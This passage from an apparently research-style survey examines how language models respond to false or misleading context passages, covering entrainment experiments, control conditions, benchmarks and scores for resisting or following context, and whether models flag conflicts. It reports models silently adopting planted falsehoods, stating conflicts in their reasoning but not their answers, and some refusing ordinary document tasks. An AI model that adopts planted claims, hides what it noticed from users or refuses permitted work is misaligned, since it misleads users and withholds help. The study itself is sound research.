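| False statement about the subject asked | 9.69 | 2.30 | −5.53 | 1.03 |
| True statement about a similar subject | 7.06 | 3.90 | −4.09 | 4.37 |
| True but unrelated statement | 3.02 | 4.61 | 3.33 | 5.96 |
| Random word | 0.82 | 1.97 | 5.54 | 8.24 |

The boost from a false statement, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich", fell to about a quarter as the models grew, while the boost from a random word more than doubled. In the Pythia models, the boost from a false statement also fell, from 4.85 to 2.06, and the boost from a random word rose from 1.68 to 2.78. Kukreja and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at ignoring false claims and worse at ignoring irrelevant words. They suggest that larger models are better both at repeating patterns from the prompt and at suppressing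 words that don't fit what the model knows, but suppression can only help when the text means something.

The boosts support this, but the leads favor large models. The correct answer's lead over a random word grew from 5.54 in the smallest model to 8.24 in the largest, so the largest model was less likely to answer with the random word, even though including the word in the prompt gave it a larger boost in that model.

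The fall in the boost from false statements also slightly overstates the improvement. About a third of the fall occurs because, without any text, the false answers already had a higher logit in the largest model (6.19) than in the smallest (3.65). The change in the lead from −5.53 to 1.03 is more convincing evidence that the larger models resist false claims better. A lead of 1.03 is still small and corresponds to odds of less than three to one.

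In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) studied 26 newer and larger models from seven families and measured whole sentences instead of single words. They tested, for example, how much more likely a model becomes to answer "Paris is part of France" when asked which country Tokyo is in, if the prompt already contains that sentence. For statements of opinion, the rise in log-probability, averaged over the sentence's tokens, was 3.91 with the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) and 3.35 with the largest (32 billion). This means each token became, on average, about 50 times likelier in the smallest model and 28 times likelier in the largest.

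True factual statements followed the same downward trend, but for false statements about the subject of the question, the rise in probability grew slightly with model size. This is the opposite of what Kukreja and colleagues found. The two studies measure different things, but both measure a change from a starting point. A larger model may initially give a false sentence such as "Tokyo is part of France" a lower probability, which leaves more room for it to rise. Until someone reports both the starting points and the final answers for the same models, it is too early to say that size protects a model from copying false claims. Liu and Chu also switched off Qwen3's reasoning to get their scores, so the results may not apply when the model reasons.

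### Mentioning the planted answer without asserting it

The extra condition suggested earlier, in which a passage mentions the planted answer without supporting it, can separate copying from the effect of the false claim. For the question about the Normans, this mention-only passage might state, truthfully, that Carolingian kings ruled the Franks in the 8th and 9th centuries. Like an irrelevant passage, it should match the false passage in length and layout. It should also contain the planted answer as often as the false passage does, and at the same distance from the question.

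In the invented results of the previous section, the model gave the planted answer to 40 of 1,000 known questions after an irrelevant passage and to 400 after the false one. Suppose that it gives the planted answer 90 times after a mention-only passage. Of the 360 extra planted answers, 50 would then have appeared without any claim about the subject, and the other 310 depend on what the passage asserts. The same subtraction works with probabilities. The targeted score of the false passage minus that of the mention-only passage is

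p(planted | false passage, q) − p(planted | mention-only passage, q)

because the probability without any passage cancels out.

Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, study attention heads using sentences that can serve as mention-only texts. Each is a true sentence about another subject, such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo", placed before a question about the capital of China. They ran 2,280 test cases on Llama-3.1-8B. In 75.5% of them, the model favored the correct answer without the extra sentence, and adding the sentence cut that answer's lead by at least 0.5 logits. The average cut in those cases was 3.86 logits, which divides the odds in favor of the correct answer by about 47. A cut of that size would take "Beijing" from 1,000 times as likely as "Tokyo" to about 21 times as likely. Many models would still answer questions about capitals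 correctly, but this is a large effect for a sentence that makes no claim about China.

Before a question about Tokyo, the model in Liu and Chu's experiment read either "Paris is part of France", which only mentions the wrong answer, or "Tokyo is part of France", which asserts it. Here is the accuracy, in percent, of their three instruction-tuned models.

| Model | No text | Wrong answer mentioned | Wrong answer asserted |
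|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.8 | 74.3 | 69.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.2 | 73.0 | 55.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 80.8 | 81.4 | 64.6 |

For Mistral, the mention didn't lower accuracy, so the whole loss of 16 points came with the assertion. For Llama, about a quarter of the loss also occurred with the mention, and for Gemma more than half. Someone who had tested only the assertion would have attributed all of these losses to false evidence. The table gives only accuracy, so it doesn't show how many of the new wrong answers were "France". The base versions of these models were much less stable. Base Gemma's accuracy fell from 57.0% to 7.6% after the mention but only to 29.3% after the assertion, which probably has more to do with how a base model continues a text than with evidence.

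A neutral mention of the planted answer is hard to write. A denial mentions the answer but is also evidence against it. Du and colleagues found that sentences with "not" had significantly different persuasion scores from plain statements in 74% of topics for open questions and 88% for yes–no questions, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. If a denial made the planted answer more likely, that would be strong evidence of copying, but the persuasion score can't show whether it did. *Knowledge After Collapse* instead quotes false claims in a conversation and labels them as unverified, but acknowledges that the label also works as a warning.

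A true statement about another subject avoids both problems, but Zheng and Shi's sentences repeat the wording of the question ("The capital of Japan is", "The capital of China is"). This repetition can cause pattern copying as well as entrainment, so the sentences may overstate the effect of a bare mention. Niu and colleagues also found that false statements about other subjects have a stronger pull than true ones. If the mention-only text is true and the misleading text is false, part of the difference between them could come from falsity alone. Testing both a true and a false version of the mention would show how much falsity contributes.

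In a multiple-choice test, the prompt already lists every option, so every answer gets some entrainment before the passage adds any. If the model replies with a letter, it can't produce that reply by copying a word from the passage. Entrainment is therefore probably a smaller problem for a test like MedMisBench than for one in which models write out a name.

Even a well-matched control accounts only for the copying that mentioning the planted answer can cause. A false passage usually also puts that answer next to words from the question, which encourages copying too. The reverse control, a passage that implies the planted answer without containing it, would help. For example, it might say that the Normans named Normandy during the two centuries before 900. If the model then answers "8th and 9th centuries", it must have used the passage's meaning, because the passage doesn't contain that phrase.

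A model can use the meaning of a passage without believing it. It might answer from the passage because it treats the question as a reading exercise, and the difference between asserting and mentioning would be just as large. *Knowledge After Collapse* examined 46 conversations in which Llama-3.2-3B first knew the answer and then accepted a false one under pressure. When asked again at the end of the same conversation, with an instruction to disregard earlier claims, the model was right 16 times. When the researchers replaced the conversation with only the original question and a neutral acknowledgment, it was right 42 times. The correct answer was still available in most of these cases, and whether the model gave it depended on what else was in the prompt. The paper adds that determining what a model represents internally requires separate evidence.

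## When following the context is the right thing to do

A model that gives the planted answer because it treats the question as a reading exercise may be doing what the user wants, but VR still counts that answer as a failure. A low VR is therefore a fault only if the user wanted to know about the world rather than the passage.

### Three requests about one passage

In the rewritten passage, the Normans give their name to Normandy in the 8th and 9th centuries instead of the 10th and 11th. If a user asks for a summary, the model should keep the passage's dates. Silently correcting them would misreport the document, though a note that they look wrong would help. If the user asks when the Normans really gave their name to Normandy, the planted answer is wrong. If the user asks the model to suppose that the passage is true and work out whether Normandy had its name before the 10th century, the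 correct answer is yes, regardless of the real date.

Several benchmarks treat departing from the context as an error. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) includes passages that contradict common knowledge and accepts only the answer that the passage supports. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that models often return to common knowledge on these passages, which lowers their scores. *GRACE* (2026) applies a similar standard to every step of a model's reasoning. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) requires a model to abstain when the text lacks the answer, even if the model knows it. That requirement makes sense for an assistant that should answer only from a company's documents, but it would be strange for a general chatbot.

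Luo and colleagues reused FaithEval's passages but counted the answer from the original science exam as correct. The five models they tested accepted these passages less often than any other passages in the study. This is good resistance under their scoring, but the same responses would be errors under FaithEval's.

For the third kind of request, Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, built a benchmark that tests whether models can reason logically from premises that contradict what they know. A model with a very high VR might do badly on it if it can't set its knowledge aside. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, warn that making a model more factual can make it less faithful to its context.

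### The same passage in different tasks

*Task Matters*, published in July 2026, tests this directly by keeping the facts the same and changing the task. It uses questions with at least two defensible answers and first determines which one the model believes. The model then reads a passage that agrees with its belief, one that contradicts it plausibly, or one that contradicts it implausibly. For example, if a model believes that a boulder made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, the plausible contradiction would attribute them to Mars's gravity and the implausible one to a dance party.

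| Task | What the prompt asks for | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-free | Copy the sentence that answers the question | The sentence from the passage |
| Contextual | Answer only from the passage | The passage's answer |
| Parametric | Ignore the passage | The model's earlier answer |
| Parametric-contextual | Combine the passage with what the model knows | Both answers |
| Retrieval-augmented | Answer from two passages that disagree | Both answers |

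Contradictions made little difference when models only had to copy a sentence, but they lowered performance in the other tasks. In the parametric task, GPT-5.2 often used the passage even though the prompt told it not to. It gave its earlier answer 89.2% of the time with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction, and 33.7% with a plausible one. It also often failed to use the passage in the contextual task, where the prompt told it to use nothing else. Its accuracy there was about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with an agreeing passage.

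The researchers also extended each plausible passage with an explanation of why its answer was right. These are the accuracies of four small open models, in percent.

| Model | Contextual task | With explanation | Parametric task | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.5 | 42.2 | 18.4 | 6.4 |
| OLMo2-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 11.9 | 7.4 |
| OLMo2-13B | 16.0 | 20.2 | 31.6 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2 | 57.4 | 48.5 | 28.1 |

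The explanation helped three of the four models in the contextual task, where the passage was supposed to decide the answer, and hurt all four in the parametric task, where it wasn't. Repeating the passage until it was as long as the explained version also helped in the contextual task, and it distracted the models less in the parametric one.

The contextual results are less secure than the parametric ones. In a separate check with Mistral-7B, *Task Matters* tested three levels of forcefulness in the prompt's instructions and concluded that the pattern stayed the same. It did in the parametric task, but in the contextual task Mistral did better with plausible contradictions than with agreeing passages at all three levels, the reverse of the main result.

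The plausible contradictions come from the original collections, whose answers people had checked, so they also aren't false evidence in the usual sense. One question is about the most common occupation in a place called Kodimunai. The model's own answer is fishing, while the passage lists fields like IT, medicine and trading. A model that switches to the passage's answer has disobeyed an instruction to ignore the passage, but its new answer isn't necessarily worse.

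Grading is another task in which a model should sometimes set its knowledge aside. In *Task Matters*, GPT-4o judged whether answers matched an answer key. One question was whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the key was "Yes". The model under test repeated the passage's advice, which included polishing the tooth with sandpaper and applying motor oil. GPT-4o marked this as incorrect because the advice was dangerous. *Task Matters* counts that as a judging error because GPT-4o was only supposed to compare the answer with the key, although its objection would help someone with a toothache more than the answer would.

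### Why every fixed rule is a straight line

Instructions can specify which source the model should follow, but many users ask a question about the world and leave that choice to the model. Pham and Tran treat the choice as a bet in which a correct answer scores +1, a wrong answer −1, and declining to answer 0. An answer that is right with probability q has an expected score of q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, so the model should answer only if q is above one half.

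Let π be the share of reliable contexts, which here means contexts whose answer to the question is right. (It plays the part that r played in the earlier formula for expected accuracy.) A fixed rule handles each passage the same way whatever π is. If S(1) is its average score on reliable contexts and S(0) its average on unreliable ones, its expected score is

S(π) = π · S(1) + (1 − π) · S(0)

which is a straight line in π.

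Suppose a model's memory is right 60% of the time, whether or not the passage is right. A rule that always follows the passage scores 2π − 1, while a rule that always answers from memory scores 0.2 for every π. Following the passage therefore scores higher only when π is above 0.6.

Now suppose 80% of false passages and 20% of true ones look dubious. Under a more careful rule, the model answers from memory when the passage looks dubious and follows the passage otherwise.

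| Rule | S(1) | S(0) | π = 0.2 | π = 0.6 | π = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the passage | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Always answer from memory | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Follow unless it looks dubious | 0.84 | −0.04 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.75 |

A different rule is best in each of the last three columns. Relying on memory is best when fewer than about 27% of passages are reliable, always following the passage is best above about 86%, and the careful rule is best in between. The careful rule uses real evidence about each passage, but its performance still changes linearly with the share of reliable passages.

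The best attainable score at each π is the height of the highest line. As π rises, the highest line changes from memory to the careful rule to always following, each steeper than the last, so the curve of best scores is convex, meaning it bends upward. Someone who knows π can get the best score by switching rules, but a fixed rule scores lower wherever another rule is better.

A fixed rule can still work well in a single setting. If a system's passages are reliable 95% of the time and will stay that way, always following them is the best of the three rules. The argument against fixed rules applies when someone builds a rule into a model and then uses it in many settings, or in one where π changes. It assumes that settings differ only in π, so that false passages are equally convincing everywhere. An attacker who writes more convincing forgeries changes S(0) too, and then knowing π is not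 enough.

A context can also be true but unreliable in this sense, like the true but inapplicable passages that Wang and colleagues tested. On questions the models could answer on their own, five of the six models gave the wrong answer suggested by such a passage between 16% and 26% of the time, but OLMo-2-13B did so 73% of the time. An estimate of π based only on whether the retrieved pages are accurate will therefore be too high.

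### Why disagreement doesn't point to the right source

It is tempting to skip π and let the model react to how strongly the passage contradicts its memory. When the two conflict, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the context is right and memory is wrong:

odds = (share of conflicts where the context is right / share where memory is right) × P(E | context right) / P(E | memory right)

Here E is the evidence the model has about this conflict. Evidence changes the odds only if it is more likely in one case than in the other.

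The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a common measure of disagreement, averages the model's probabilities with and without the passage, then measures how far each set is from that average. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 80% and 20% without the passage, and 30% and 70% with it. The divergence is about 0.13 nats, and it would be the same if the two sets were swapped. But if the first answer is correct, the passage did harm in the original case and would do good in the swapped one.

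A symmetric measure like this could still happen to be larger when memory is right, so Pham and Tran checked using AdaCAD, a method that strengthens the influence of the context in proportion to the divergence. When Llama-3.1-8B was given wrong contexts, the average divergence was 0.345 on questions it could answer correctly without context and 0.343 on questions it got wrong without context, so the divergence didn't help in choosing between memory and the context.

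AdaCAD had the highest score of any method when the contexts were right. When they were wrong, on the questions Llama could answer without a context, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer 70% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary prompt. Nearly all the extra wrong answers replaced refusals. AdaCAD was correct 12.7% of the time and the ordinary prompt 12.0%, so their VR would be almost the same.

### GRACE

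Pham and Tran's benchmark, also called GRACE, tests fixed rules by changing only the context of a question. Each question comes with four versions of the context, each a small set of linked facts from Wikidata, a public database. One contains the facts that lead to the right answer, one lacks a necessary fact, one has facts that lead to a wrong answer, and one contains both the right facts and the wrong ones. The model's closed-book answer is the same in all four cases, so only the context can explain a difference in score.

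The results below are for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, on 675 questions. Each score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Method | Right facts | Missing fact | Wrong facts | Right and wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 70.5 | 37.3 | −63.9 | 46.5 | 22.6 |
| Astute RAG (relies more on memory) | 40.1 | 24.6 | −8.4 | 30.4 | 21.7 |
| USC (picks among several sampled answers) | 71.6 | 45.9 | −56.9 | 57.2 | 29.4 |
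| Pham and Tran's method | 64.3 | 44.1 | 17.9 | 55.0 | 45.3 |

The ordinary prompt and Astute RAG have almost the same average score, but which one does better depends on π, the share of contexts that are right. The ordinary prompt scores higher only when π is above 0.65. When a quarter of the contexts are right, it scores −30 and Astute RAG scores 4. When nine in ten are right, it scores 57 and Astute RAG scores 35.

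Pham and Tran's method has the model write short notes, six times, from its own knowledge about the question and the supplied facts. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true. The model then reports separately what the context supports and what its own knowledge supports. Finally, a second trained component, the selector, estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right and adjusts the answers from the context to the π the user entered.

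The adjustment multiplies an answer's odds by the odds of π and divides the result by the odds of 25%, the share of right contexts in training. Suppose the selector gives an answer from the context a probability of 40%. At π = 0.25 the probability stays at 40%, and the system declines to answer. At π = 0.75 the odds grow ninefold, which raises the probability to 86%, and the system gives the answer.

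With π set to the true share of right contexts, the method beat the best alternative by about 26 points when 10% or 25% of contexts were right, and by 21 points when half were. Most of the gain comes from the notes. With wrong contexts, Qwen kept only 8.2% of the answers it could give alone when using the ordinary prompt, a very low VR, but 67.0% when using the notes. Some wrong contexts were easy to spot because 101 of the 675 gave George Washington as the answer, including to a question about the children of the musician Fela Kuti. Leaving out those 101 barely changed the overall score.

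The advantage disappears when nearly all contexts are right, because following them is already the best policy. It also disappears when the model has little relevant knowledge. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions about housing law, Qwen was wrong 60% of the time without a context, and the method scored 2.0 compared with 11.4 for the ordinary prompt. On question types where the model had little knowledge and the contexts were unaltered, the two scored about the same.

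Results on the documents from ClashEval were mixed, partly because 89% of them contained altered answers. With Llama, a method that ignored the document and declined to answer 62% of the time scored −9.5, while Pham and Tran's method scored −29.1. The selector was trained on database facts and was badly overconfident on ordinary prose, and supplying the right π doesn't help much when a system's other probabilities are wrong.

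### What this means for VR and RR

VR and RR describe a straight line too. Among conflicts in which exactly one source is right, let ρ be the share where it is the context. If the test questions are typical of those conflicts, then

accuracy = ρ · RR + (1 − ρ) · VR

FR is the midpoint of this line, and a reader who has only the midpoint can't find any other point on it. With both scores, anyone can put in their own ρ. GPT-4, with a VR of 50 and an RR of 88, would be more accurate than Bard, with 54 and 68, unless the context were right in fewer than about one in six of these conflicts. (With GPT-4's other reported RR, 81, the figure is about one in four.)

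ρ is usually lower than π, because a model that knows a lot has few mistakes for a right context to correct. If the model knows a share p of the answers and contexts are equally reliable on all questions, then

ρ = π(1 − p) / (π(1 − p) + (1 − π)p)

If 90% of contexts are right, ρ is about 0.69 for a model that knows 80% of the answers, but only about 0.32 for one that knows 95%. The second model's memory is right in about two thirds of the conflicts. VR therefore matters more as models learn more, provided the questions are about things they could have learned.

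Lai and Huang asked six models about events that happened after their training ended. Without a passage, the models answered between 1.3% and 10.0% of the questions correctly. With a false passage, o4-mini gave the planted answer to 82.3% of the questions in one set of 902, even though the prompt let it use its own knowledge. It's hard to call that bad judgment, because the model had a coherent news report and, in most cases, no knowledge that contradicted it.

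Scoring true and false passages separately also shows whether a new prompt makes a model less accurate when the passage is true. Lai and Huang tried a prompt that warned of misleading passages and told the model to put its own knowledge first. On events from before the end of training, all five models they tested gave the planted answer less often, and their accuracy with true passages changed by less than one point. On the 902 recent questions, where o4-mini had no knowledge to fall back on, its rate of planted answers fell from 82.3% to 75.2%, but its accuracy with true passages also fell by 2.5 points.

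### Flagging the conflict

Models in the RGB benchmark were told to point out errors in their documents. Luo and colleagues measured how often models do so without being told to. They used false documents that contradict the answers to the 86 questions all five of their models reliably answer. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each response explicitly pointed out a conflict between the document's main claim and what the model knew.

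In a multiple-choice version, which also drew on two older collections, the models had to justify their answers in a few sentences. Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the responses flagged it. GPT-5.4 flagged it most often. The psychology questions misled the models most, and the models flagged the conflict least often in those questions.

Luo and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can give the planted answer. In silent adoption, which was more common, the model follows the document without mentioning a conflict. In flagged adoption, it points out the conflict but follows the document anyway. Flagged adoption was most noticeable in Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.6-27B.

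Every model kept its own answer more often when it flagged the conflict. This doesn't prove that noticing a conflict helps a model resist, because justifying an answer that contradicts the document naturally involves mentioning the conflict. To find out, someone would have to prompt models to look for conflicts and see whether they then kept more correct answers.

A model that silently adopts the context's claim sometimes mentions the conflict in its reasoning. Gemini and the two open models, Qwen and DeepSeek V4 Pro, mentioned the conflict substantially more often in their reasoning than in the justification shown to the user. Claude Sonnet 5 did the reverse. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) found a similar gap for prompts that assign a model two incompatible personas. When asked directly whether the personas were compatible, models raised the problem in 96% of responses, but during an ordinary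 task they stated it in 7% and hinted at it in another 43%.

In a second experiment, the models had to use the false document in a realistic task. They received the article that recommends the wrong procedure for a stab wound, along with a request to expand someone's personal study notes or update an emergency department's protocol. As with the summary of the Norman passage, the user wants the model to work with a document, but someone writing a hospital protocol would not want it to repeat a dangerous mistake. The user literally asked the model to follow the document, but a good response would also point out the error.

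GPT-5.4 usually completed the task, and it corrected the false claim more often than the other models did. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often, but flagged the conflict less often when it complied. These were the only two models that complied less when the stakes were higher. All five flagged the conflict less often when the false claim was more plausible. The overall rate fell from nearly 100% for the least plausible documents to about 25% for the most plausible, whose errors users are least likely to catch.

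Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware LLMs Fail to Flag Misleading Contexts*, found that misleading contexts often make models confidently wrong. A system that automatically added the missing warnings whenever a model was unsure would therefore miss many of these cases.

### Is a model misled if it flags the falsehood?

Suppose a model recommends the wrong procedure for the stab wound but adds that the article contradicts standard practice. There is a good case for not calling the model misled, because it has identified the claim that needs checking, and a doctor who reads the whole response has enough information to avoid the mistake. If the user asked for a summary, this response is close to ideal.

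The opposing argument is that people act on the final answer. They may skim the explanation or never see it, and a program that reads only the letter of the chosen option discards it. A model that points out the conflict but still chooses the wrong procedure has also failed to help the user decide between the two, which is what the user needed most. For a direct question about the world, I think this argument is stronger, and choosing the planted answer should still count against VR even when the model flags the conflict.

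A wrong answer that comes with a warning shouldn't count as the same failure as a silent one, and Pham and Tran's results show how much the difference can matter. When the context was wrong, Qwen gave a wrong answer without warning 69.2% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 11.1% of the time with their method. About half of the wrong answers under their method came with a warning, so it was wrong about 22% of the time overall. It would therefore mislead between 11% of users, if everyone acts on the warnings, and 22%, if nobody does. Pham and Tran haven't tested how people respond to the warnings.

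Warnings can also be false alarms. The method flagged a conflict in 76.9% of wrong contexts and 12.7% of right ones. If nine in ten contexts were right, about 60% of warnings would be false alarms, and users might reasonably start to ignore them. A flagging rate, like RGB's error detection rate, should therefore be reported with a false-alarm rate.

It would be better to record the answer and the flag separately, with both false and true passages. With false passages, this gives four results: the correct answer with or without a flag, and the planted answer with or without one. A correct answer without a flag can still leave a user badly off. The doctor gets the right procedure for this patient but doesn't learn that the article is wrong, and may well use it again for the next patient.
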